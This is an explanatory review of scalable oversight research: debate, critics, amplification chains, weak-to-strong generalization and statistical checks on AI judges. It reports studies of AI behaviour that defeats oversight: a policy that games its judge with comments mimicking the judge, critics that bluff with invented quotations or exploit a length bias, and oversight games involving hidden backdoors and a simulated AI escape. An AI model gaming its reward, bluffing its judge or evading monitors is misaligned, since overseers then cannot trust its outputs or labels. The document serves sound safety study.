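Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, did run that kind of training at Google DeepMind. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution, and the model's reward was the share that favoured the solution. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which received the remaining share. If six verdicts favoured the solution, the model earned 0.75 as solver and 0.25 as critic.

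Without a critic, the policy soon learned to exploit the judge. It added comments to its solutions that were made to look like the judge's own, and about 90% of its answers contained them by 30% of the way through training. Reward kept rising while accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
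| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and known answers. The higher peak is a modest gain, but avoiding the later decline matters more because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, which also prevents a critic from explaining a subtle error properly. They think debate training by default produces critics that exploit the judge, unless developers add such restrictions. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, because it learned from the reward to attack them anyway. Kenton and colleagues report that Wells and colleagues ran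 similar experiments on easier problems and found that accuracy rose, but the critic misled the judge with spurious objections.

Rebuttals helped in one case, when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The critic then often bluffed, for example by making up quotations from the solution, and easily swayed the judge. When the solver could reply, the judge focused more on the mathematics, and its accuracy nearly matched that of the normal judge with a critic. Elasky and colleagues' critics had no training that rewarded bluffing, which may be why rebuttals added nothing in their study.

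### Does debate help people more than AI judges?

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI judges on little-known facts about science and technology. A judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. One topic was whether US policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or only supported exploratory research. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

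Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. After consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be chance. When groups of people judged the debates and the researchers combined their verdicts in a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. These are real improvements, but a single person who had read a debate was still a poor source of labels, since guessing would give 50%. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but their figures (50.6% before and 58.4% after, p = 1.0) don't support that.

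Results for AI judges were mixed. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall may be due to chance. The AI judges had less room to improve than people did, so the comparison is less clear than the paper's title suggests. Adding more AI judges did not significantly improve the verdicts under any of the rules tested. In discussions among similar judges, minorities gave up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones, while the reverse was true in diverse panels.

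A developer who replaces human judges with AI judges therefore can't assume that debate will help the AI judges in the same way. An AI judge may be more accurate than a human before the debate and still gain nothing from the arguments.

### What if nobody in the debate knows better?

Debate should be most useful when the judge has a false belief and the critic knows it is false, but the critic still has to persuade the judge. Kenton and colleagues used known answers to reward a critic for moving the judge towards the true verdict. The critic learned this slowly, although the same model could learn to classify solutions accurately when that was its only task. The researchers suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or its verdicts too noisy.

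If the critic has learned the same error as the policy, it can't point that error out. Suppose the policy, critic and judge have all learned from outdated sources that two drugs are safe to take together. The policy recommends the combination. Training rewards the critic for objecting, so it may flag a missing dosage or a vague sentence, but it won't mention the drug interaction. The judge rejects the objection and rewards the answer. People might then trust the answer more because it had passed a critique.

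In the earlier example, 8% of wrong answers fooled every judge on the panel. A critic with the same blind spots could help the judge reject other wrong answers, but the false-positive rate couldn't fall below 8%. In experiments by Elasky and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues, the critic was another copy of the model that wrote the answer, and the judge usually came from the same family. Elasky and colleagues found that the critics erred mostly by failing to object to wrong answers. Shared blind spots could explain this pattern, but so could difficult problems. A critic that can run the code or look up current medical guidance would add information that none of the models had.

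### From code to values

In a debate about the homeschool curriculum without evolution, the critic might object that college biology courses assume some knowledge of evolution, which the judge could check. The policy might reply that a warning to the parent would be enough. But the debaters could eventually agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether a chatbot should follow a family's wishes when that means leaving out well-established science. The judge would then have to decide by its own standard. The debate may have raised a consideration that the judge would have missed, but it doesn't show whether the judge weighs such considerations as people would.

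Irving and colleagues anticipated this doubt, writing that someone could reasonably expect debate to work for telling cats from dogs but not for complex moral questions, where people may hold on to mistaken first reactions. They suggested testing whether more rounds of debate reduce bias on a subject where people's unaided answers tend to be biased. Kenton and colleagues expect an AI judge to be worse at distinguishing sound reasoning from flattery or merely plausible-sounding arguments when a question has no objective answer. Elasky and colleagues are more hopeful that a critic could break a vague judgement into smaller claims that a judge can check, but they haven't tested this.

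Debate can also introduce its own biases. Carro and colleagues had both debaters write at the same time because their earlier work, which used subjective questions, had found that judges can favour whoever speaks second. On a mathematics problem, an answer key would reveal these errors. On the curriculum, a developer could swap the speakers' order and see whether the verdict changes. If it did, the developer would know the label was unreliable, but not which verdict to keep.

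## Can a chain of ever stronger judges stay tied to human judgement?

Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped a judge somewhat weaker than the model it judged in three of five pairings. But if the policy becomes much stronger than any judge people have checked, one step of this kind may not be enough. Several proposals therefore use a chain, in which people check the first judge, that judge helps them check a slightly stronger one, and so on until a judge is strong enough to judge the policy. There is little evidence that this works for preference labels, and in one of the most direct tests the intermediate models did not improve the results.

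### Splitting up a judgement

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), at OpenAI, proposed iterated amplification in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* for work too large for one person to judge. The person splits a question into smaller ones, copies of an AI model answer those, and the person combines the answers. Developers then train the model to give the combined answer directly. Copies of the improved model can help the person with slightly harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

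Christiano and colleagues use the example of comparing two transit designs, which is easy to adapt to preference labels. Suppose a policy has written two reports for a city, each a hundred pages long, one recommending a tram line and the other a bus line, and a developer needs to know which is better. The developer reads neither in full, but asks the model which report has the sounder cost estimate, which predicts passenger numbers better, and whether either leaves out a serious risk.

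The model can answer the cost question because people split up similar questions in earlier rounds. They asked which past projects a report used for comparison, then kept splitting the questions until each depended on a single fact, such as whether a figure on page 84 matches its source. The model now answers that the tram report understates construction costs by 10% and that the bus report ignores a year of street closures. The person decides which fault is worse, and that decision becomes the label.

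The person still chooses the questions and decides how much each answer counts. For example, the person judges whether a year of closed streets is worse than a 10% overrun, which is partly a question of values. But the person takes most of the answers on trust and can easily check only the smallest ones.

The person's role shrinks further during training. Christiano and colleagues train a second model to predict how the person would split questions and combine answers, and this model then produces the training data. Human judgement then affects the labels only through the examples used to train the second model. If none of those examples includes a question about wheelchair access, the second model may not generate one either.

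They tested the method on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network, with a hand-written program in place of the person. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on the right answers. It needed only tens of thousands of examples of splitting a problem, while the other model needed tens of millions of right answers. They acknowledge that these tests don't show whether people can split up real questions well.

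### Training helpers for the next judgement

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, DeepMind, 2018) proposed a related method called recursive reward modelling. People first train a model on a task they can judge, such as checking whether a research paper reports its experiments accurately. That model then helps them judge a second model, which writes papers, and the second can help them judge a third.

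A person would still pick the better transit report, but after reading a helper's review. People would also have trained the helper by judging its reviews. The next model learns from the person's choices through RLHF instead of copying an answer, so it may also learn to exploit faults that both the person and the helper miss.

Leike and colleagues compare their argument to mathematical induction. People can check the first judge. If a judge is sound and gives people good enough help, the next judge they train will also be sound. Every judge in the chain is therefore sound.

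The second premise depends on four assumptions. Judging the next model's work with help has to be easier than doing the work. The person's questions must also cover everything that matters, because if nobody asks about noise, training may push what the reports say about it in any direction. Leike and colleagues suggest having one model propose the questions and another look for omissions. The helper must be reliable on the new, harder questions as well as on the ones people have checked. Finally, the next judge has to learn the intended standard from the labels.

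Finally, correct answers to the parts must add up to a correct judgement of the whole. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises this problem for AI systems that do safety research. Their individual results can contain undetected systematic errors, and the way those results are combined can also be flawed.

### What happened with whole books

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) tried this kind of splitting on novels. A version of GPT-3 summarised short passages, then summarised the summaries, until it had a summary of the whole book. At each level, labellers compared summaries only with the model's direct input, so they never had to read the book. Reading it would have made each label more than 50 times as expensive.

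To test the result, two people read each of 40 new books and rated the summaries. Slightly more than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, a score that human summaries also sometimes received, but on average the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones.

A mistake in summarising *Pride and Prejudice* shows how an error can pass through the levels. In one passage, someone asks for the main character's hand, meaning he wants to dance with her. The model had only that passage and wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage". Labellers at the next level would have seen this summary instead of the original passage, so a longer summary that repeated the proposal would have looked accurate. Wu and colleagues found that such errors compounded, and that full-book summaries got lower ratings than the summaries at any single step.

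If someone suspected this mistake, they could expose it by tracing the claim back to the original passage. Something that no summary mentions is harder to recover. Wu and colleagues give the example of resentment that builds up through small details, each too minor to include. A slant in the tram report made up of hundreds of small wording choices could disappear in the same way.

### Ten links

Mathematical induction works because each step preserves the property with certainty. Suppose instead that each of ten links independently preserves soundness with probability 0.95. The chance that the whole chain does so is

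0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

For the chain to have a 95% chance, each link would need about 99.5%.

The chain is a good deal more likely to hold if people check each new judge before using it and repair the failures they catch. If they catch half of the failures, each link has a 97.5% chance of holding and the whole chain about 78%. If they catch four-fifths, the chain's chance rises to about 90%.

Later links might also repair earlier damage. Let p be the chance that the current judge is sound, and suppose the next link has a 20% chance of restoring soundness that an earlier one lost. Then

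next p = 0.95 × p + 0.20 × (1 − p)

After ten links, p is about 81%, and it never falls below 80% however long the chain becomes. Without repair, p falls towards zero. Even a fairly unreliable method of repair can therefore matter more than shortening the chain.

It is hard to find a check that doesn't share the judge's mistakes. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes "intermittent oversight", in which a person assisted by the model checks the model whenever it changes. The model's help probably has the same blind spots as the model, so the chance of repairing the errors they cause may be close to zero. Leike and colleagues left open whether errors would grow along the chain or training could reduce them.

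### Measuring single links

The figure of 0.95 is invented. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated how often oversight succeeds by having language models play four games against each other. In one, a model hides a backdoor in a program and an overseer inspects the code. In another, a judge tries to pick the right side in a debate. The other two were Mafia, in which villagers try to identify a secret killer, and a simulated attempt by an AI to escape from a company.

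"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" rated each model's skill as overseer and as the model being overseen, related those ratings to the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, and calculated how often a chain of overseers would succeed. It multiplied the success rates of the links and chose the number of links that gave the best result. With a gap of 400 points between the first overseer and the final model, the estimated success rates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for backdoors and 9.4% for the escape game. The debate figure is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. Success generally fell as the gap grew.

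Whether more links help depends on how well an overseer does against an equally capable opponent. Suppose it wins 97% of games against such an opponent, and both sides' skill in the game, measured in Elo points, rises point for point with general ability. Against an opponent 1,000 points stronger, a single link succeeds 9% of the time. If five links of 200 points each cover the same gap, each succeeds 91% of the time, and all five succeed 62% of the time. With 20 links, the chain succeeds 44% of the time, because the small risks of failure accumulate. If the overseer has no advantage against an equal opponent, extra links only make the chain less likely to succeed.

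Engels and colleagues measured single links and calculated how whole chains would perform. They warn that dependence between real links could make errors either compound or shrink. They also instructed the stronger models to defeat oversight, whereas a judge of ordinary answers may just be mistaken. The percentages are therefore poor estimates of how a chain of preference judges would perform, but they show that a chain can fail often even at its best length.

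### Can people get good labels from an unreliable helper?

Every chain starts with people who rely on a model they can't fully trust. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed testing this situation with a method known as sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which the model is better than typical people but worse than experts. Non-experts use the model to do the task without expert help, and experts then grade the result.

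In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran a simplified version at Anthropic. Participants answered exam questions from MMLU and questions about 5,000-word stories from the QuALITY collection. They had five minutes per story question, too little to read the whole story, so they were in much the same position as someone judging a long report. They could question a chatbot freely.

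| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone | 57% | 59% |
| Model with the best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Vote among people with the model | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People working with the model did considerably better than the model did alone. For the stories, they asked it for quotations and checked them against the text. For the exam questions, they learned to trust its facts more than its arithmetic, and asked about each option separately.

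The experiment was easier than real oversight because participants saw the correct answer after each question and could learn which approaches worked. Bowman and colleagues also excluded one of the five participants on each task for doing too well without help. The exclusion makes sense for a test of non-experts, but it may have made the model look more useful.

Misplaced confidence is probably the most worrying result for a chain of judges. On 84 of the 100 exam questions, the participants' combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, but only 81% of those answers were right. Anyone who treated those answers as certain and used them as labels would have passed errors to the next judge. The benefits also may not carry over to other work, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that in other studies of people working with AI, the benefits depended heavily on the task.

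### Learning from a weaker supervisor

If some errors do get through, a strong model might still learn the right lesson from flawed labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. They measured success by

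gap recovered = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy of the same large model when trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered half the gap.

Students almost always beat their supervisors. On language tasks, the strongest students often recovered about half of the gap. But when predicting which ChatGPT answers people preferred, they usually recovered only about 10%. Reward models make this same prediction, so this result is the most relevant to preference labels.

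Burns and colleagues also tried a chain, with two intermediate models between the supervisor and the final student. It clearly helped on chess puzzles, where students learned well from slightly weaker supervisors and badly from much weaker ones. In preliminary experiments it helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on preferences. Recovery on those tasks hadn't fallen as the size gap between supervisor and student grew, so smaller steps had less to improve.

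### The supervisor's meaning or its mistakes

Suppose a weak judge usually prefers the more accurate of two reports but sometimes picks the less accurate one because it sounds confident. A student trained on the judge's labels could learn to pick the more accurate report or to pick whichever one the judge would. Both rules fit the correct labels, but only the second fits the mistaken ones, so a student that fits every label perfectly has also learned the judge's mistakes.

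A student can still learn the rule the judge was meant to apply if that rule is easier to learn than the judge's errors, for instance because pretraining already gave the student a good concept of accuracy. Unlike scattered errors, a consistent bias toward confident prose is easy to imitate, and it is the kind of error that would pass from one judge to the next.

Burns and colleagues found signs of both kinds of learning. Students copied some of their supervisors' errors, but larger students copied fewer. When the supervisor was much weaker, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as the student began to fit the errors. On language tasks, results improved greatly when the researchers also rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where these contradicted the labels. For the weakest supervisor and strongest student, typical recovery rose from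 about 25% to nearly 80%.

Like the sharpening described earlier, this method helps only if the student already leans towards the right answer. Researchers need an answer key to tell whether a student that departs from its supervisor's labels has fixed a mistake or made a new one.

Using tasks with known answers also makes the method look better than it may be in practice. The small supervisors learned from correct labels, which don't exist for many questions of value. The researchers checked their methods against correct answers many times while developing them, though they held back GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks. They found that stopping training at the best moment could raise recovery on language tasks by 15 percentage points, but finding that moment required the correct answers.

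The student's pretraining text also probably included similar questions with good human answers, so the weak labels only had to bring out something it had already learned. Pretraining text may not include examples of judgements that people can't make. The students also had little practice at imitating small models, whereas a future model trained on human writing will probably be very good at predicting people's mistakes. Burns and colleagues raise both concerns. They also didn't use the resulting reward models to train a policy, so nothing in the experiment could learn to exploit the remaining errors.

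### When does the student improve on its supervisor?

Later work has tried to explain when this kind of learning succeeds. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes that the supervisor must be accurate on new cases and have well-calibrated confidence, and that too much training makes the student copy the supervisor's errors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes that earlier explanations all assume the student has some advantage, such as greater capacity or an early end to training, and asks whether the student needs one.

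Oliveira and Paquette (2026) report in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* that, in a simplified type of neural network, the student's error can be proportional to the square of the supervisor's. Halving the supervisor's error would then cut the student's to a quarter. But the improvement can be smaller or disappear, depending on the task and when training stops.

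*Trust Functions* (2026) reports that weakly supervised students still tend to perform worse than those trained on correct labels. It also warns that confidently wrong labels do much more damage when the new cases differ from those the supervisor learned on. A chain of judges creates this difference by design, because each link moves to harder cases. The paper's remedy is to learn when to trust the weak supervisor.

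Li and Cai (2026) prove in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that a developer may be unable to choose good supervisors by studying their labels and where they disagree, even with unlimited unlabelled data. They construct two cases that have the same supervisor labels and the same student predictions, and differ only in the truth. In one case, a student that learns from the first supervisor has an average squared error of 4.25, worse than the supervisor's 3.25. In the other, the student's error is 8.25, better than the supervisor's 11.25.

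Li and Cai's proof covers students whose predictions depend linearly on the labels, a much simpler case than fine-tuning a language model. But the developer would face the same problem without that simplification, because the same labels can be compatible with more than one truth. In their setting, correct labels for a sample of cases can supply the missing information, and the number of correct labels needed to choose between supervisors doesn't depend on the size of the student's internal representation.

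## How many human labels does it take to check an AI judge?

Li and Cai's proof implies that a developer may need some correct labels to tell a good supervisor from a bad one. These usually come from people and cost money. A few hundred are enough to detect a badly faulty judge, but not to rule out thousands of bad labels among a million. Combining human labels with the judge's verdicts reduces the number of human labels needed, but by at most about half if the judge is no more accurate than the policy.

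A developer checks an AI judge by comparing its verdicts with a more reliable source, such as a careful person, an expert or an answer key.

### Random, targeted and known-answer checks

In a random spot check, people review a random sample of the judge's verdicts. Suppose they review 300 and find no errors. If the judge were wrong 1% of the time, this would happen about 5% of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. If the judge has produced a million labels, they could still include about 10,000 wrong ones.

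In general, n verdicts without an error give an upper limit of about 3/n.

| Verdicts reviewed without an error | Error rate could still be | Bad labels in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

Google's *Build an expert judge*, on Chrome for Developers, advises that 30 labels from a domain expert are "infinitely better than 300 from non-experts". That is sensible for finding out whether a judge misunderstands the task, but 30 labels can't show that the judge is accurate. A large developer could probably afford 30,000 human labels at Lambert's price of a dollar or more each, but not if each label took a doctor an hour.

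A low average error rate can also hide a group of cases that the judge always gets wrong. Suppose one prompt in 200 concerns self-harm and the judge is wrong about all such prompts. A random sample of 300 prompts has a 22% chance of containing none of them.

People can find more errors per hour if they review pairs where errors are likely, such as pairs on which two judges disagree. The developer must then weight the results by how common each kind of pair is. Suppose the judges disagree on 10% of pairs. People review 150 of those and find that the main judge got 30 wrong (20%), then review 150 of the rest and find 3 errors (2%). The main judge was wrong on 11% of the reviewed pairs, but its estimated error rate across all pairs is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 2%, or 3.8%. The sample must include pairs on which the judges agree, because they can all be wrong. Kohli's panel of nine judges was wrong on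 9.1% of its unanimous verdicts.

A third kind of check uses questions whose answers the developer knows but keeps from the judge and out of training. Zhou's hidden answer key showed that accuracy stayed near 20% while the judge's pass rate rose to 94%. Such a check can run throughout training without new human labels, but it covers only the kinds of question that have known answers.

Developers can also plant failures and see whether the judge catches them. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes 21 AI judges that monitor MagicSchool, a set of AI tools for schools, for problems such as risks to student safety. When failures are rare, most flags are mistaken. If one message in 10,000 is unsafe and a judge wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones, about 100 of every 101 flags are wrong. At MagicSchool, only 0.6% of flags were correct at first. The team softened the rubrics and required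 repeated runs of a judge to agree before it raised a flag, which increased the share to 49%.

A judge that flags less often may also miss more real failures, so the team tested the new versions on a synthetic set of egregious failures. All 21 judges caught every one. This is good evidence that they still detect the worst cases, but subtle real failures are probably harder to catch.

### Netflix's weekly check

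Netflix has used regular human checks on a judge that reviews short explanations of its recommendations. An explanation might say that a film is a heartfelt holiday romance much like one the member has watched. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes tests with members in which a model wrote hundreds of thousands of explanations a week, and the judge passed or failed each one on three essential criteria. After a failure, the model received the judge's reason and tried again, up to three times, before Netflix dropped the explanation. Netflix didn't use the judge to train the model, though the paper mentions this as a possible future use.

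Each week, people re-scored about 300 explanations. Netflix sampled separately from those that passed on the first attempt, those that passed after a rewrite and those it dropped. It favoured newer titles, where it thought the judge was most likely to go wrong. Checking the rewritten explanations separately makes sense because repeated attempts give the judge more chances to accept a bad one. If the judge accepts 10% of bad drafts and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of four bad drafts passes is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

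At least three people rated each explanation, and their majority verdict counted as correct. Netflix set an alert for any week in which the judge scored more than two standard deviations below the average rater. If three raters catch 90%, 86% and 82% of the bad explanations, their average is 86% and the standard deviation is 4 points, so the judge must catch at least 78%. In a harder week, with raters at 90%, 80% and 70%, the threshold falls to 60%. Kong and colleagues chose this rule so that the judge wouldn't be penalised for cases people also find hard, but it makes the check more lenient as raters disagree more.

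The judge triggered no alerts during a five-week test. This is only moderately reassuring, because the check's precision depends on how many bad explanations the sample contains. If 30 of the 300 explanations were bad and the judge caught 86% of them, the margin of error on that 86% would be about 12 percentage points.

The reviewers also noticed faults that hardly affected the agreement scores. Some explanations met every criterion but were confusing, and others compared stand-up specials that shared tags but came from very different cultural contexts. FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026), a Japanese article about Netflix's blog post of 14 October, adds that some explanations met a criterion with a single empty adjective such as "exciting". When such a fault recurred, Netflix's experts rewrote the guidelines that both the raters and the judge used. A person had to approve any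 change to the judge's rubric.

### Combining many AI labels with a few human ones

The same human labels can also help a developer measure the policy. Suppose the developer wants to know what share of its answers are good. The judge checks 100,000 answers and passes 75.5%. People re-score 500 of them, drawn at random, and pass 71%. The judge had passed 77% of those 500, which suggests that the sample was slightly better than average. The developer can adjust for this:

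estimate = human average on the sample + λ × (judge's average on everything − judge's average on the sample)

If λ is 1, the estimate is 71 + (75.5 − 77), or 69.5%. The judge passed six points too many in the sample, so the developer subtracts six points from the judge's overall 75.5%. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced this method. If λ is 0, the judge has no effect on the estimate. *PPI++* (2023) chooses λ from the data, because the original method can be less precise than human labels alone when the judge is poor.

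With the best λ and far more AI labels than human ones, the gain depends only on ρ, the correlation between the judge's scores and people's scores for the same answers:

worth of each human label = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

| Correlation | Worth of each human label | Human labels saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 25% |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 49% |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 81% |

A correlation of 0.7 therefore has about the same effect as doubling the number of human labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) shows how to calculate the correlation from a judge's error rates. Suppose 70% of answers are good, and the judge passes 95% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. It agrees with people 87.5% of the time, but the correlation between its verdicts and theirs is only 0.69. With 500 human labels alone, the margin of error is about 4.0 percentage points. Adding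 the judge's verdicts reduces it to 2.9, which would otherwise take about 960 human labels.

The judge's 100,000 verdicts alone would give an estimate of around 75.5%, with a margin of only 0.3 points, when the true figure is 70%. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, found the same problem when comparing translation systems. Intervals calculated from a language model's scores alone should have contained the true difference 95% of the time, but did so only about 30% of the time. Combining those scores with human ones brought the figure close to 95%, and the intervals were still narrower than with human scores alone. Gao and colleagues also warn that the usual statistical test can be overconfident when there are few human labels.

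The formula squares the correlation, so even a judge that tends to prefer worse answers can help with measurement, because the human labels show which way it errs. The same judge would be a very bad source of preference labels. The method corrects the average but leaves the individual verdicts unchanged. In the example, the developer learns that the judge's pass rate is about six points too high, but not which answers it wrongly passed, so a policy trained on those verdicts would still learn the judge's mistakes.

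Another approach is to work backwards from the judge's error rates. If the judge passes 95% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, and 75.5% overall, the share of good answers must be (75.5 − 30) / (95 − 30), or 70%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds both rates into a more elaborate estimate and lets them vary between kinds of output. The approach works only if the rates still hold for the answers being evaluated.

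### Why a judge saves least on the best models

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can't cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. In that case ρ² is at most 0.5, so each human label combined with AI labels is worth at most two human labels used alone. The limit holds however many AI labels the developer collects, for any method that gives an unbiased estimate from a random sample of right-or-wrong verdicts.

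For example, suppose a model gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and the judge's verdict is also wrong on 100 of the 1,000. In the most favourable case, the judge rejects all 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones. Even then, only half of its rejections are correct. The correlation between its verdicts and the correct ones is 0.67, which makes each human label used with the judge as informative as 1.8 human labels used alone.

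This limit matters most at the frontier, because the newest model is often better than any model available to judge it, and experts' time is also most expensive there. A developer evaluating a weaker model can use a stronger judge. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to four. When a model judges its own answers, the limit of two applies unless the model is better at judging answers than at producing them. Critics and debate might help by making judging easier.

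Dorner and colleagues calculated how many human labels an AI judge could save on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of chatbots with expert verdicts. The judge reduced the number of human labels needed by less than half in every case except when leading models of 2024 judged a much weaker Llama 2 model, and on MMLU the reduction was often much smaller. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped somewhat. Halving the number of expert labels is a real saving, but a test that needed 2,000 would still need about 1,000.

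People are still needed even when a judge agrees with them often. A judge that agrees with the truth 85% of the time can overrate one model by 15 points and underrate another by 15. It can even reverse a ranking. Suppose there are 100 questions with two options each, and the judge answers 80 correctly. One model gets those 80 and 10 others right, while a better model gets the same 80 and 15 others right. If the judge grades against its own answers, it marks right answers wrong and wrong answers right on the other 20. The first model then scores 90 and the better one 85.

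### What benchmarks of judges measure

Public benchmarks are a cheaper check because someone else has already paid for the labels. On RewardBench and JudgeBench, a judge or reward model compares pairs of answers, and its score is the share of pairs in which it prefers the answer labelled as better. According to Kong and colleagues, these benchmarks cover general correctness, safety and instruction-following, but they are fixed and don't represent particular uses such as Netflix's.

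There is little evidence that such scores predict how good the trained policy will be, and what exists is not very encouraging. Accuracy on a fixed set of answers predicted training results poorly in both Lee and colleagues' experiments and the loophole experiments by Lyu, Zhao and Qin. Unlike the answers in a benchmark, those a judge has to assess change during training and as models improve. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a judge's ability to cope with newer models as a separate question.

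To find out how well a judge's benchmark score predicts the quality of policies trained with it, a developer could train several policies with different judges and have people rate the policies. But noise in the ratings can hide a real connection. *When Can You Ship on Offline Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) discusses a similar problem for AI products, where developers want to know whether tests on fixed prompts predict how users will respond. In one example, a test that explains 60% of the real variation in user results appears to explain only 24%, which would happen if 60% of the measured variation were due to chance. So a weak correlation between benchmark scores and people's ratings of the policies wouldn't prove that the benchmark is useless.

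In Netflix's test, members who saw explanations watched 0.2% more titles that were new to them than members who saw none, and 0.3% more of their sessions led to a successful play. But every explanation in the test had passed the judge, so the result doesn't show whether a more accurate judge would have helped.

### Labels that anyone can recompute

Reviewers might work faster if each label came with the steps that produced it. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, October 2026) proposes a way to store those steps for safety labels. A language model assigns the prompt a topic and answers nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether the user wants step-by-step instructions and whether the reply is a refusal. Eight handwritten rules turn the topic and answers into a verdict on each reply, and a fixed ranking of verdicts determines the label.

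In one case, a user asks for examples of boring and entertaining advertising by lawyers. The model classifies the topic as harmless, one reply as useful and the other as a refusal. Under the rules, the useful reply is "helpful compliance" and the other is "unjustified refusal", which ranks lower, so the useful reply is preferred. Anyone with the records can recompute the label without running the model again, and can dispute a particular classification, rule or ranking. An automated check confirmed that rules with different verdicts never apply to the same reply. If no rule applies or the two verdicts rank equally, the pair gets no label.

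The label can still be wrong if the model misreads the prompt. Lyu and Rahmani compared the model with six human raters on 200 prompts. It wrongly found a request for step-by-step instructions in 43 of the 182 prompts they could compare. It also failed to give usable values for eight prompts (4%), all among the 22 that involved harmful requests about self-harm, so the failure rate in that group was 36%. Lyu and Rahmani didn't check the values assigned to the replies against human judgement. The rules are also crude, since any substantive reply to a request for instructions on a sensitive topic counts as harmful, even if it offers a safe alternative.

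When the same model judged the replies directly, it reversed 93 of the 443 rule-based labels compared. Training on the rule-based labels produced a policy that refused 40.5% of harmless prompts that looked unsafe, while training on the direct verdicts produced one that refused 45.6%. Both policies refused about 85% of toxic prompts. The rule-based method had selected the pairs, so the comparison doesn't show that that method is generally better.

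Recorded steps could make human labels more useful, because a reviewer who finds a faulty rule can correct every label that depends on it. Lyu and Rahmani haven't yet tested whether reviewers find more errors this way. They also cite Norman and colleagues, who studied two deployed judges that gave highly repeatable verdicts while strongly favouring answers in a particular position. Reproducing a label is therefore no evidence that it is right.

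### What a larger sample can't fix

All these calculations assume that the reviewers can recognise the right verdict. If the judge is wrong 1% of the time, the reviewers are wrong 5% of the time, and their errors are independent, they will disagree on about 6% of pairs, mostly because of the reviewers' mistakes. The audit will miss any mistakes that the judge and the reviewers share. More labels only give a more precise estimate of how often the judge agrees with these reviewers.

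Using another AI model as the reference has the same problem. In the test of software ratings that Wahi describes, human experts scored only 15 of the 54 items, and a model calibrated against those experts scored the other 39.

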